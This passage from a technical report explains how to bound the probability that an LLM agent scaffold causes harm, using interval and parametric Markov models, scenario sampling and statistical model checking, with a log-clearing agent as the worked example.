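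For the probability of ever reaching a state, both readings give the same bounds, because each bound is attained by probabilities that stay the same whenever the agent returns to the same situation. For other questions, the bounds can differ. Suppose an agent finishes in each round with a probability p between 0.4 and 0.6, and we want the probability that it finishes in exactly the second round. If p is the same in every round, this is (1 − p)p, which is at most 0.25. If p can change between rounds, the maximum comes from using 0.4 in the first round and 0.6 in the second, which gives 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The checker's bound of 0.36 is still valid for a fixed p, but it is looser than necessary.

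### One step of robust value iteration

Robust value iteration adds one step to each pass of ordinary value iteration: it first finds the worst transition probabilities that the intervals allow. Suilen and colleagues give a sorting method for this inner step. To maximise harm, it works as follows:

1. Sort the successors by their current probability of harm, highest first.
2. Give every successor its lower bound, and compute how much probability is left over.
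3. Go down the list and raise each successor to its upper bound until the leftover runs out. The successor at which it runs out gets whatever remains, and those further down keep their lower bounds.

From "working", the successor with the highest probability of harm is the guard check, followed by "working" itself and then "done". The lower bounds add up to 0.0123 + 0.252 + 0.671 = 0.9353, which leaves 0.0647 to assign. Raising the guard check to 0.0307 uses 0.0184 of this. The remaining 0.0463 goes to "working", which rises from 0.252 to 0.298, below its upper bound of 0.309. "Done" stays at its lower bound of 0.671. From the guard check, harm gets its upper bound of 0.176 and the retry gets the remaining 0.824.

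With these transition probabilities, the probability of harm from "working" rises over successive passes to 0.0054, 0.0070, 0.0076 and 0.0079, approaching 0.0080. The checker sorts the successors again in every pass because their order can change as the values do. To minimise harm, it sorts them in reverse order. The probability of moving to "done" then rises to 0.728, the probability of moving to the guard check stays at 0.0123, and the minimum probability of harm is 0.0008.

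### The range for the log-clearing agent

The probability of eventual harm therefore lies between about 0.08% and 0.80%, around a point estimate of 0.28%. The formula from the hand calculation gives the same ends:

H ≤ 0.0307 × 0.176 / (0.671 + 0.0307 × 0.176) ≈ 0.0080

H ≥ 0.0123 × 0.049 / (0.728 + 0.0123 × 0.049) ≈ 0.0008

The range depends on the intervals for a, c and g. The interval for b does not affect it, because b stays inside its bounds at both extremes. Each of the three intervals has a 5% error rate, so by the union bound the range holds with at least 85% confidence. If only the upper limit matters, only errors in one direction count for each interval. These have a 2.5% chance per interval, so the developer can be at least 92.5% confident that harm is no more than 0.80%.

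For 95% confidence in the whole range, each interval needs an error rate of 1.67%. This widens the range to 0.06% to 0.96%, so the requirement P≤0.01 [ F harm ] still holds, but only just. With the Hoeffding intervals from the table, the same log gives a range from 0 to 2.2%, which is too wide to show whether the requirement holds.

The calculation also shows which data to collect next. The guard's interval is based on only 100 tests and contributes more to the width of the range than c does. If the developer ran 900 more guard tests and the share of blocked commands stayed at 90%, the range would shrink to between 0.14% and 0.55%. If the developer instead collected 9,000 more model calls and the frequencies stayed the same, the range would be 0.12% to 0.58%. Guard tests are also cheaper, because they don't involve the language model.

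These ranges are cautious because they assume that a, c and g all take their worst values at the same time. The proposals and the guard tests are separate samples, so it would take bad luck in both for c to be at its highest and g at its lowest. A standard approximation that lets such errors partly cancel gives a narrower 95% interval of about 0.14% to 0.60%. Unlike the interval model, though, it assumes the errors are roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, which is doubtful with only ten guard failures.

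### Intervals that include zero

If a log contains 500 failed checks on a backup and no successful one, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the chance of success runs from 0 to 0.0074. The agent never succeeds if that chance is 0, but it eventually succeeds with probability 1 if the chance is positive, however small. The interval for the probability of eventual success therefore runs from 0 to 1, and more failed checks won't narrow it.

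If an interval includes both zero and positive values, the transition may or may not exist, but the checker's initial graph search depends on which transitions exist. Bahmani and colleagues call an interval MDP stable if every interval either has a lower bound above zero or is exactly zero, and unstable otherwise. The same log can produce either kind, depending on how the intervals are computed. The Clopper–Pearson interval for c has a positive lower bound, whereas the Hoeffding interval includes zero.

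For many questions about scaffolds, a lower bound of zero causes no problem. For example, the highest probability of harm depends on the upper bound for c, so a lower bound of 0 gives nearly the same answer as 0.0001. A step limit also helps, because the checker can then run one pass per step without the graph search.

Some methods require every lower bound to be positive. The developer can meet this condition by replacing 0 with a tiny number, but in the backup example that changes the lowest answer from 0 to 1. The replacement is justified only if something other than the log, such as the scaffold's code, shows that the transition is possible. Bahmani and colleagues say that models learned from data are naturally stable because every observed transition gets a positive probability, but a dangerous transition missing from the log would get probability zero.

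#### Properties that never finish

Zeros matter most for properties about behaviour that goes on forever, such as "the agent makes a backup again and again". To check such a property in an ordinary MDP, the checker finds the states from which the property can hold with probability 1, then computes the highest probability of reaching them. Bahmani and colleagues show that this method also works for stable interval MDPs, using the worst-case probabilities the intervals allow, but fails for unstable ones.

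Their abstract counterexample can be retold as a story about a backup agent. In each round, the agent can either make a backup or request an upgrade. A requested upgrade breaks the agent with probability 2/3, and otherwise leaves it running and making backups forever. After a backup, the system may upgrade the agent automatically, with a probability that could be anything from 0 to 1. An automatic upgrade breaks the agent with probability only 1/3.

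The best policy is to keep making backups. If the automatic upgrade never comes, the agent makes backups forever, which satisfies the property. If it does come, the agent survives with probability 2/3. So the policy guarantees at least 2/3. But a checker that maximises the chance of reaching the safe, upgraded state would reject this policy, because nature can postpone the automatic upgrade forever. It would instead choose the policy of asking for the upgrade, which succeeds only 1/3 of the time.

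An unstable model therefore has to be treated as a game between the policy and nature. The checker turns the property into an automaton that tracks whether the run is meeting it. Some compact automata have to guess what will happen later. In a stable model these guesses only have to work against chance, so an automaton that is "good for MDPs" is enough, but in an unstable model they also have to work against an opponent, which requires the stricter "good for games" kind. The game can be exponentially larger than the interval MDP, because a single row may have exponentially many extreme distributions for nature to choose from.

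The method can handle large models if they are stable. Bahmani and colleagues tested it on models of a drone and a space shuttle with up to 7,200 states and 14.9 million transitions, after checking that each was stable. On one model with 1,600 states, their exact algorithm converged after about five rounds of improving nature's choices.

### Experiments with learned interval models

#### Learning while acting

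*Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) presents a learner that can be interrupted at any time. It starts with the list of possible transitions and gives each uncertain one a probability interval from 0.0001 to 0.9999. It then repeatedly explores using the policy that would be best under the most favorable probabilities in the intervals, updates the intervals with the new counts, and computes a robust policy, which is the best one under the least favorable probabilities.

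The experiments compared two kinds of interval, one based on Hoeffding's inequality and one called linearly updating, with plain point estimates and with UCRL2, an established reinforcement-learning algorithm adapted for the comparison. The linearly updating method treats the old interval as if it came from a small number of earlier samples, between 5 and 10 at the start, and averages it with the new data. The comparison covered six test problems, with 100 repetitions of each experiment.

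Linearly updating intervals were the first to produce an optimal policy, although Hoeffding intervals did about as well on some problems. In a chain of 30 states where a wrong action usually sends the agent back to the start, both kinds needed about 100 runs and UCRL2 needed more than 100,000. In a betting game with a 20% chance of winning each bet, the three interval-based methods played optimally throughout, while point estimates led the agent to a suboptimal policy from which it took almost 10,000 runs to recover. Point estimates also tended to overestimate how well the policy would perform, whereas the interval methods usually underestimated it.

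However, a safety claim needs more than a good policy, and both kinds of interval have problems here. If the same 1,000 proposed commands are processed as one batch, with the starting values from the experiments, the linearly updating interval for c runs from 0.0198 to 0.0297, only about half as wide as the Clopper–Pearson interval. If c is 0.02, a log with 21 destructive commands already produces an interval entirely above the true value, and intervals computed this way would miss the true value in about 45% of logs.

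The Hoeffding version comes with a PAC guarantee for the whole model, but the paper's formula divides each interval's half-width by the number of transitions, whereas a union bound divides the error rate. For 30 transitions and 1,000 visits per state at 95% confidence, the paper's formula gives ±0.0014 instead of the correct ±0.060, so a developer shouldn't copy it.

#### Cars that see through a neural network

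*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) studies vehicles with a learned component inside ordinary control code. In one of its two systems, a neural network estimates a car's position from an image, and a controller then decides how to accelerate. This resembles an agent scaffold, with the network in place of the language model. The controller and the physics are known, so only the network's errors need intervals.

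The other system is synthetic. A vehicle has to get close to a waypoint within 100 steps without hitting a barrier, using noisy estimates of where the waypoint is. The researchers divided the area into 576 square tiles, collected 200 estimates on each, and computed Clopper–Pearson intervals for the probability of each possible error. PRISM then checked the resulting interval MDP, which had about 16,000 transitions. The guaranteed probability of success was 0.69 from the corner farthest from the waypoint and 0.84 from the closest of the ten starting points. In simulation, the vehicle succeeded every time.

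Most of that gap probably comes from the abstraction. In a separate test with different tile sizes, the guarantee was 0.036 for tiles one unit wide, 0.695 for tiles of 0.75 and 0.9998 for tiles of 0.5. (The main result of 0.69 also used tiles of 0.5, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.) When one tile covers many situations, the checker has to allow for every move possible from any of them. Of the transitions found in either the model or the real system, only about a fifth appeared in both. Coarse states in a model of a scaffold could have the same effect, and then more calls to the language model would do little to improve the guarantee.

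For the car with the camera, PRISM guaranteed a 99.9% chance of reaching the top of a hill within 200 steps. But in both reported starting states, the car was already close to the top and moving at or near its maximum speed.

The stated 95% confidence also needs correcting. It holds for each tile separately, not for the model as a whole, because the error rate is divided by the number of possible estimates in a row but not by the number of tiles.

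Their last step has no counterpart in the agent studies. After moving the system to a new environment, they collected fresh data and computed, for each tile, the probability that the new error rates still lie inside the old intervals. They used the median over all tiles as a score. The score was between 0.65 and 0.78 in four datasets from the original environment, and 0 in ten datasets with a strong bias in the estimates. But those ten were easy cases, because the success rate had fallen from 100% to 51% or less. They left out milder shifts because they couldn't label them with certainty. A median can also hide a problem in a few tiles. For an agent, the error rates in the rare state where it proposes destructive commands could fall far outside their intervals without affecting the score.

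### No interval MDP of an agent scaffold so far

No published study appears to have used an interval MDP to check an agent scaffold. The survey by Dantas and colleagues includes only one study of probabilistic safety, *PROBGUARD* by Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, and the Markov chains in that study contain only point estimates.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* comes closest, since it gives 95% intervals for the transition probabilities in its chains. Their median width is about 0.11 and the maximum is 0.34. The paper argues that the final results inherit this uncertainty because they depend continuously on the transition probabilities, but it doesn't pass the intervals to a model checker. The effect could be large. In the chain named after the ReAct design, the probability of moving from a tool call straight to success is 0.064, with an interval from 0.039 to 0.094, and the probability of moving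 straight to failure is 0.067. If an agent stayed in that state until it succeeded or failed, and the failure estimate were exact, its chance of success could be anywhere from 37% to 58%.

Two other studies use intervals without a Markov model of the agent. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) bounds how reliable a language model is on each type of task and combines the results into an overall range, but it does not model transitions between steps. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that estimates the risk of a data leak before each tool call. To model a tool that removes personal data, for example, an engineer tests it on labelled examples and takes the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on its failure rate. The monitor then computes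 the highest probability of a leak consistent with these bounds, allowing for any correlation between failures, and blocks the call if that probability exceeds a threshold. The monitor evaluates only what the agent has done so far and the call it is about to make, whereas an interval MDP would also cover the steps that might follow.

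## Parametric models: one unknown used in many places

A scaffold often makes the same model call at several points. Suppose the log-clearing agent copies each old log to an archive before deleting the original, and asks a second language model, the reviewer, to approve each of the two commands. If the reviewer approves each command with the same unknown probability p, then p determines two rows of the model. An interval model treats those rows as separate unknowns. A parametric model names the unknown and writes the transition probabilities as formulas, here p and 1 − p, so p has the same value in both rows.

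### What separate intervals lose

If the reviewer approves the copy but rejects the deletion, which happens with probability p(1−p), the server ends up with two copies of the log. Suppose the developer knows only that p lies between 0.4 and 0.6. As with the agent that finishes in exactly the second round, the probability ranges from 0.16 to 0.36 if each decision has its own interval, but only from 0.24 to 0.25 if both share one p. It could reach 0.36 only if the reviewer approved 60% of copies and 40% of deletions, which a shared p rules out.

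Sharing an unknown doesn't always narrow the range. With a shared p, the probability that the reviewer approves both commands is p², which runs from 0.16 to 0.36, the same range as with two separate unknowns. The range shrinks only if raising p makes the outcome more likely at one point and less likely at another. The developer can still pool the recorded reviews from both points, and twice as much data makes the interval for p about 30% narrower.

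Sharing p assumes that the reviewer approves copies and deletions at the same rate, and a wrong assumption can do more harm than a wide interval. Suppose the reviewer approves 70% of copies and 30% of deletions. The pooled estimate is 50%, so the model gives the duplicate log a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but the true probability is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. More data would only narrow the interval around the wrong answer. The developer should therefore compare the counts at each point where a parameter appears before sharing it.

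### From a chain to a formula

A checker can solve a parametric chain without knowing the parameter values. State elimination removes the states one at a time and adjusts the remaining transitions to keep the reachability probabilities the same. The survey *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (Jansen, Junges and Katoen, 2022) describes its two operations, adding short-cuts around a state and removing loops.

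Take the original log-clearing agent, without the reviewer and with unlimited retries. It has these transitions:

| From | To | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| working | done | a |
| working | working | b |
| working | guard check | c |
| guard check | harm | 1 − g |
| guard check | working | g |

To remove the guard-check state, the checker multiplies the probabilities along each path through it. This gives a direct transition from "working" to "harm" with probability c(1−g) and another from "working" back to itself with probability cg. Adding cg to the existing probability b of staying in "working" gives b + cg.

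The agent can go round this loop any number of times before it leaves, so the probability of harm is a geometric series:

H = c(1−g) × [1 + (b + cg) + (b + cg)² + …] = c(1−g) / (1 − b − cg)

Because a + b + c = 1, the denominator equals a + c(1−g), and so

H = c(1−g) / (a + c(1−g))

This is the formula from the hand calculation, and the same procedure also works on much larger chains. In PRISM, the developer declares a constant without a value, as in `const double c;`, and names it as a parameter when running the checker.

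The formula holds only for parameter values that give every transition a nonzero probability. For the agent that keeps checking on a backup, where each check succeeds with probability p, state elimination gives p/p = 1 as the probability of eventual success, but the correct value is 0 when p = 0.

### Which component to test next

A formula has derivatives, which measure how strongly the answer reacts to each unknown. For the log-clearing agent,

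∂H/∂c = a(1−g) / (a + c(1−g))²

∂H/∂(1−g) = ac / (a + c(1−g))²

Multiplying each derivative by the width of the unknown's interval gives a rough estimate of how much that unknown adds to the range for H. With the 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals from 1,000 model calls and 100 guard tests, the results are:

| Unknown | Estimate | Derivative of H | Interval width | Contribution to the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
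| a, correct command | 0.70 | −0.004 | 0.057 | 0.02 percentage points |
| c, destructive command | 0.02 | 0.142 | 0.018 | 0.26 percentage points |
| 1−g, guard misses | 0.10 | 0.028 | 0.127 | 0.36 percentage points |

The guard contributes more to the range than c does, as the interval model also showed. The derivative for c is five times as large in magnitude, but the guard's interval is about seven times as wide.

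The next test should be the one that shrinks the range most for its cost. An interval's width is roughly proportional to 1/√n after n tests, so one more test narrows it by a fraction of about 1/(2n). One more guard test narrows the range by about 1/200 of 0.36 points, and one more model call narrows it by about 1/2,000 of 0.28 points (a and c together), so the guard test narrows it about 13 times as much.

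*Quantitative Verification with Adaptive Uncertainty Reduction* (Alasmari, Calinescu and colleagues, 2021) automates this kind of decision with a tool called VERACITY. The tool builds on an earlier method, formal verification with confidence intervals, which computes an interval for each unknown, derives a formula for the property, and combines the two into an interval for the property's value. If the limit in a requirement falls inside that interval, there isn't enough data to decide whether the requirement holds, so VERACITY runs another round of tests. It gives more of the round's testing budget to components with large derivatives and favours requirements whose limit is near the middle of the interval. If a requirement already looks likely to fail, the tool focuses on testing that one, because a single violation ends the check.

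The main example is a service that monitors patients at home and relies on three outside services, each with an unknown failure rate. To verify three requirements at 95% confidence, VERACITY used 55,000 units of testing budget, while splitting each round's budget equally used 125,000. Across 33 random variants of the problem, VERACITY needed a smaller budget than equal splitting in 70% of cases at 90% confidence and in 85% at 99% confidence. The researchers simulated all the test results.

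VERACITY's rule leaves out the width of each unknown's interval. For the log-clearing agent, it would allocate about 84% of the next round's budget to model calls because c has the largest derivative, even though the next guard tests would narrow the range faster at equal cost. A developer who already has uneven amounts of data should multiply each derivative by the width of that unknown's interval, as in the table.

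### Checking a whole region of values

Often the developer only needs to know that a requirement holds for every combination of values in some region, such as the box formed by the confidence intervals, and doesn't need the formula. The interval model already established this for the log-clearing agent. Harm always rises with c and falls with a and g, so its maximum of 0.80% occurs at a corner of the box.

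The reviewer example is harder because the worst p isn't at either end of its interval. *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (2016) introduced parameter lifting, which handles such cases. It first gives each state its own copy of the parameter, so the two reviews can have different values. It then replaces each copy with a nondeterministic choice between the lower and upper bound. The result is an ordinary MDP whose minimum and maximum probabilities bound the original model's probability for every p in the interval.

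The first step throws away the sharing, so for p between 0.4 and 0.6 lifting gives 0.16 to 0.36 again. The remedy is to cut the region into pieces and check each one separately. Within a small piece, the copies can't differ by much:

| Pieces | Lowest bound | Highest bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.275 |
| 8 | 0.23 | 0.2625 |
| True range | 0.24 | 0.25 |

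If the requirement allows duplicate logs in at most 30% of runs, a single cut is enough to prove it.

Lifting works if the region is a box and each transition formula is linear in each parameter. According to the 2016 paper, it can handle models with millions of states and thousands of parametric transitions, and it settles at least 95% of the parameter space fairly quickly. But Jansen and colleagues report an exception, a model of a protocol by which five processes recover from a faulty state. The model has only one parameter and 33 states. Lifting settled 64% of the parameter range within milliseconds but only 2% more in the next hour, while a solver for polynomial inequalities settled 99% in 15 seconds.

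The number of parameters is a more serious limit. Halving each of k intervals produces 2^k boxes, and the survey puts the practical limit for lifting at about 15 parameters, unless the sharing hardly affects the answer.

#### Why many unknowns are hard

No algorithm is likely to remove this limit. Junges, Katoen and colleagues (2020) proved in *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* that deciding whether some parameter values make a reachability probability at least one half is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial in many variables has a real root. That problem is at least as hard as any in NP. The reachability problem stays that hard even for chains without loops in which every transition probability is a constant, x or 1 − x, for some parameter x. A safety check must decide whether some values push the probability of harm strictly above a threshold,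 which is also NP-hard. With a fixed number of parameters, however, the problem for Markov chains can be solved in polynomial time.

Exact formulas have the same problem. If an agent must pass n checks with different failure probabilities x₁ to xₙ, its probability of success is (1−x₁)(1−x₂)…(1−xₙ). Multiplying this out gives 2ⁿ terms, more than a billion for 30 checks. In *Accelerating Parametric Probabilistic Verification*, Jansen, Corzilius and colleagues (2013) therefore store polynomials as products of factors where they can. They also eliminate states loop by loop. On a model of an anonymous-messaging protocol with 198,201 states, their program took 61 seconds, while PARAM, an earlier tool, took nearly 13 hours. But PARAM was usually faster on a model of a fault-tolerant circuit.

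A large number of states is not necessarily a problem. The survey describes a circuit model with about 300,000 states whose formula took 90 seconds to compute and had 4,640 terms. A scaffold with hundreds of states may use only a few different prompts and tools. If each prompt behaves the same wherever it appears, the model has few unknowns and these methods are practical, but the model may have hundreds of unknowns if the developer estimates every row separately.

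### Fitting shared unknowns to recorded data

Sometimes two transitions depend on the same unknowns without having the same probability. Suppose the agent proposes a destructive command with probability x on tidy servers and y on cluttered ones. The overall rate is 0.8x + 0.2y in a fleet where 20% of the calls are on cluttered servers, and 0.5x + 0.5y in a fleet where half of them are. The developer knows these percentages but not x and y.

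Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, use such formulas to combine the data. Their method first pools the counts of all transitions with the same formula and computes a confidence interval for each formula. It then keeps only the parameter values that satisfy all the intervals at once. If the rate is between 0.015 and 0.025 in the first fleet and between 0.035 and 0.05 in the second, then

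0.015 ≤ 0.8x + 0.2y ≤ 0.025

0.035 ≤ 0.5x + 0.5y ≤ 0.05

The company wants to use the agent in a third fleet, where 35% of the calls are on cluttered servers. It has no data from that fleet, so an interval model would have to allow any rate from 0 to 1. But the new rate, 0.65x + 0.35y, is the average of the other two fleets' rates, so it must lie between 0.025 and 0.0375.

The method gives a PAC guarantee that, if the formulas are correct, the true parameter values lie in the remaining region with probability at least 1 − δ. It divides δ among the distinct formulas instead of among all the transitions, which also narrows the intervals.

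Finding the best policy for this region exactly is NP-hard in general, so the researchers use conservative approximations. The most practical one finds the smallest and largest values each formula can take in the region, then runs robust value iteration on an interval MDP with these tighter bounds. This last step treats the rows as independent again. For the reviewer with p between 0.4 and 0.6, it would still give 0.16 to 0.36, because the method gains its precision from the data, not the final calculation.

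The researchers added the method to PRISM and compared it with separate intervals that already used pooled counts. Both used 100,000 simulated runs at 99.9% confidence. These are the bounds for the largest version of four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | States | Unknowns | Separate intervals | Joined through parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (probability) | 294,458 | 6 | 0.628 to 0.920 | 0.754 to 0.850 |
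| Mars rover (probability) | 1,749,083 | 6 | 0 to 0.877 | 0.599 to 0.635 |
| Betting game (expected reward) | 93,825 | 2 | 17.5 to 263 | 56.5 to 65.5 |
| Glider (expected reward) | 4,757 | 4 | 66.4 to 35,254 | 75.6 to 76.0 |

For the rover, the more precise method took only slightly longer, 2,306 seconds instead of 2,169. But it solves two optimisation problems for every distinct formula, and it timed out after two hours on a betting problem with 185,209 formulas.

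All the benchmarks are standard planning problems, and the researchers gave the method the correct formulas. For an agent, a developer would have to guess them. The method can partially check these guesses, because wrong formulas can leave no parameter values that fit all the intervals. With correct formulas, this happens with probability at most δ. If the company later measured a rate between 0.05 and 0.06 in the third fleet, no x and y would fit, and something besides clutter would probably be affecting the rate. But the check wouldn't catch a reviewer who treats copies and deletions differently, because the method pools those counts before it compares anything.

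### Unknowns that differ from site to site

So far each unknown has had one true value. But if a company installs its agent at hundreds of customer sites, each site may have its own a, c and g, depending on how tidy its servers are and which tools they run. More runs at one site don't reduce the differences between sites. It makes more sense to treat the sites as draws from a population and ask how a new site is likely to compare with the others.

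The scenario approach answers this by sampling. In the simplest case, the developer picks N sites at random, finds the exact probability of harm at each, and notes the highest one, M. With confidence 1 − η, the share of sites in the population with a probability of harm above M is then at most

ε = 1 − η^(1/N)

If more than a share ε of all sites were worse than M, the probability that a random sample of N sites missed all of them would be at most (1−ε)^N = η. With 300 sites and 99% confidence, ε is 1.5%. Reducing ε to 1% takes 459 sites. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the model, the number of parameters or the way sites vary.

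In practice, the developer has only an estimate for each site. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024) extend the guarantee to this case in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*. They learn an interval MDP for each sampled environment and use its worst-case result, which is valid for that environment with probability at least 1 − γ. Because a few of these results may be wrong, the bound on ε must be somewhat larger. With 300 environments, γ = 0.0001 and 99% confidence, the bound was 2.7%.

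In one of the six benchmarks, a drone has to reach a target in unknown wind. The method guaranteed a success probability of 0.710, just below the true worst value among the sampled environments, 0.711. The drone did worse than the guarantee in about 0.3% of new environments, well below the bound of 2.7%. The developer can get a better performance guarantee by ignoring the worst few sampled environments, but the 2.7% bound then rises to 5.2% for five ignored environments and 7.5% for ten.

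These results used up to a million simulated runs in each environment, which is impractical for most language-model agents. With fewer runs per site, the guarantee would still hold, but the bounds for each site would be wider, so M would be higher.

#### What the guarantee covers

Suppose the company tests 300 sites under these conditions, and the highest upper bound on the probability of harm is 1.4%. It can then claim, with 99% confidence, that at most 2.7% of the sites in the population have a probability of harm above 1.4%.

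The claim doesn't limit how dangerous those few sites are. If harm were certain at all of them, the average probability of harm at a new site could be as high as 0.027 + 0.973 × 0.014, or about 4.1%. The claim also doesn't apply to a particular customer, or to customers unlike those in the sample. If the first 300 customers were volunteers with well-kept servers, it covers only customers of that kind. The developer also has to finalize the agent's prompts and policy before looking at the test sites, which is why Schnitzer and colleagues use separate environments for training and verification.

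#### Sampling to avoid a large formula

The scenario approach can also approximate a formula that is too large to compute. Liu, Turrini and colleagues (2023), in *Scenario Approach for Parametric Markov Models*, sample parameter values, solve the chain for each and fit a simple polynomial to the results. Their tool found polynomials for more benchmarks than PRISM and Storm could solve exactly. Chi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models*, extend the method to MDPs, where the best policy may change with the parameters.

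With confidence 1 − η, the polynomial is within a margin λ of the true answer for all but a share ε of the parameter values. This share is measured over the distribution from which the researchers drew the values, usually a uniform one, not over real sites. For the log-clearing agent, the dangerous corner is where c and 1−g are both in the top fifth of their ranges. That corner is only 4% of the area spanned by the two ranges, so with ε = 5% the polynomial could be badly wrong throughout it without violating the guarantee. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that a claim about every parameter value needs a separate verification step.

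## Statistical model checking: estimating by simulation

The runs used in statistical model checking can come from the real agent or from a fitted model of it, and this choice determines what the result means.

A developer can run the real scaffold many times in a test environment and count the runs that end in harm. This needs no state abstraction or Markov assumption, because the developer only has to recognise harm when it happens. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for retesting agents after every change, uses this method because building an explicit state model of such an agent would be infeasible. However, every run takes time and costs money.

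Simulating a fitted model takes much less computation. PRISM's simulator draws each step at random from the model's description and never builds the full list of states, so it can handle a scaffold model with a billion possible states. But the stated error covers only the sampling from the model. If the developer of the log-clearing agent fits a chain by counting from a log of 100 model calls that contains no destructive command, a million simulated runs will contain no harm. The 95% interval for the probability of harm will then run from 0 to 0.0004%, although the agent's true probability is 0.28%.

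### A fixed number of runs

The simplest method chooses the number of runs in advance. With n independent runs, the observed share of harmful runs exceeds the true probability by ε or more with probability at most e^(−2nε²), and the same limit applies to errors in the other direction. Setting the sum of the two limits to δ and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of at most ε = 0.01 with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the formula requires 18,445 runs. It is Hoeffding's inequality solved for n, so, like the Hoeffding intervals, it requires more runs than necessary for rare events. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* that Clopper–Pearson intervals achieve the same precision with at most 9,701 runs, and with fewer if the probability is close to 0 or 1. An error of 0.01 is far too large for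 estimating a harm rate of 0.28%, but with ε = 0.001 the formula requires 1.8 million runs.

According to Bhardwaj, one complex run on a frontier model costs $5 to $15, so 18,445 runs would cost about $92,000 to $277,000. Simple tasks are much cheaper. Bhardwaj's own experiments, with five models and three scenarios, cost $227 for 7,605 runs, or about three cents per run.

Time can be as much of an obstacle as money. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues, 2026) added a language model to a classic simulation of segregation, in which residents of two groups move to another square if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. One of about 320 residents used a small local model, at temperature zero, to determine which neighbours were similar. The statistical model checker MultiVeStA estimated the share of satisfied residents at each of 60 steps, with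 95% intervals at most 0.1 wide. Twenty runs were enough with or without the language model, but they took about 2 seconds without it and 8,917 seconds with it, because each run made 61 model calls of about 7.3 seconds each.

Twenty runs were enough because the share of satisfied residents hardly varies from run to run. A yes/no outcome such as harm varies much more, so by the formula it would take 738 runs to get an interval of the same width. At 446 seconds per run, 18,445 runs would take 95 days. The researchers also found no significant difference between the two versions, but one resident can directly change the share by only about 0.3 percentage points, which is hard to detect with intervals this wide.

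#### Intervals that promise too much

Many tools compute intervals that miss the true value more often than they should. According to PRISM's manual page *Statistical Model Checking*, the default method for estimating a probability takes the observed share plus or minus a multiple of √(v/n), where v is the estimated variance. If no run ends in harm, v is 0 and the interval contains only 0. For the log-clearing agent, 5.8% of samples of 1,000 runs contain no harm, so these samples alone make a 95% interval miss the true value more often than the 5% it allows.

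Budde and colleagues found that only two of the ten available tools that let the user specify the desired precision used a provably valid method by default. MultiVeStA's method was not provably valid, because it recomputes an approximate interval after new runs and stops once the interval is narrow enough. The researchers recommend Clopper–Pearson intervals with the number of runs fixed beforehand.

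### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

A developer who only wants to know whether a requirement holds can often stop much earlier. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which Håkan Younes and Reid Simmons brought into model checking in 2002, updates a score after every run and stops when the score crosses one of two limits.

For the requirement P≤0.01 [ F harm ], the developer first picks a rate that is clearly acceptable, such as p₀ = 0.005, and one that is clearly too high, such as p₁ = 0.015. After n runs with k harms, the score is

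Λ = k ln(p₁/p₀) + (n − k) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

The score measures how much better p₁ fits the data than p₀ does. Each harmful run adds 1.10 and each harmless run subtracts 0.0101. If each kind of wrong verdict is allowed a 5% probability, the test rejects the agent when the score reaches ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 and accepts it when the score falls to −2.94.

An agent that causes no harm passes after 292 runs, and each harm delays acceptance by about 110 runs. The test rejects an agent that causes three harms in the first 37 runs. For the log-clearing agent, whose harm rate is 0.28%, the test needs about 420 runs on average, whereas a fixed-size test with the same error rates needs just over 1,000.

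The indifference region is the range between p₀ and p₁, where the test may give either answer. An agent with a harm rate of 1.2% violates the requirement but has a good chance of passing. A narrower region reduces this problem but requires more runs.

Bhardwaj applies the test to agents that should complete at least 90% of their tasks and counts a drop to 80% as a regression. A fixed-size test needs 109 runs to detect this drop. *AgentAssay* reports that the sequential test needs an average of 52 runs if the agent has not regressed and 34 if it has, but Wald's formula, as printed in the paper, gives about 54 in both cases, which is still about half the fixed-size number.

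#### Looking at the data repeatedly

The sequential test checks the pass rate against a single threshold. Developers often want an interval for the rate instead, and want to see it narrow as they add runs. In another example from *AgentAssay*, an agent passes 90% of its runs, and the developer must show that its true pass rate exceeds 85%. The verdict is "inconclusive" with 50 or 100 runs and "pass" with 200. A developer who checks at 50, 100 and 200 runs, stopping when the verdict changes, has computed three 95% intervals, so the chance that at least one of them misses the true rate is above 5%.

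The problem gets worse with every look. Kueffner and colleagues prove that if the developer keeps recomputing the usual intervals forever, including Hoeffding and Clopper–Pearson, the probability that they exclude the true value at some point can be 1. A simple remedy is to divide the permitted 5% error among the looks, for example 3.04% for the first, a quarter of that for the second, a ninth for the third, and so on. But this treats each look as a separate experiment, even though the looks share most of their data.

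Confidence sequences make better use of the overlap. One version that Kueffner and colleagues use keeps every rate q for which

[k! (n − k)! / (n + 1)!] / [q^k (1 − q)^(n−k)] ≤ 1/δ

The numerator is the probability of the observed sequence of outcomes, averaged over all possible rates, and the denominator is its probability if the rate is q. If q is the true rate, the ratio behaves like a gambler's fortune in a fair game. It starts at 1 and its average stays at 1, so the probability that it ever exceeds 1/δ is at most δ. The developer can therefore check the interval after every run and stop at any time.

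This freedom makes the interval wider. For three harms in 1,000 runs, the formula gives 0.007% to 1.64% at 95% confidence, while a Clopper–Pearson interval computed once gives 0.06% to 0.87%. Only the Clopper–Pearson interval lies entirely below 1%. If harms continued at the same rate, the confidence sequence would also fall below 1% after about 2,700 runs.

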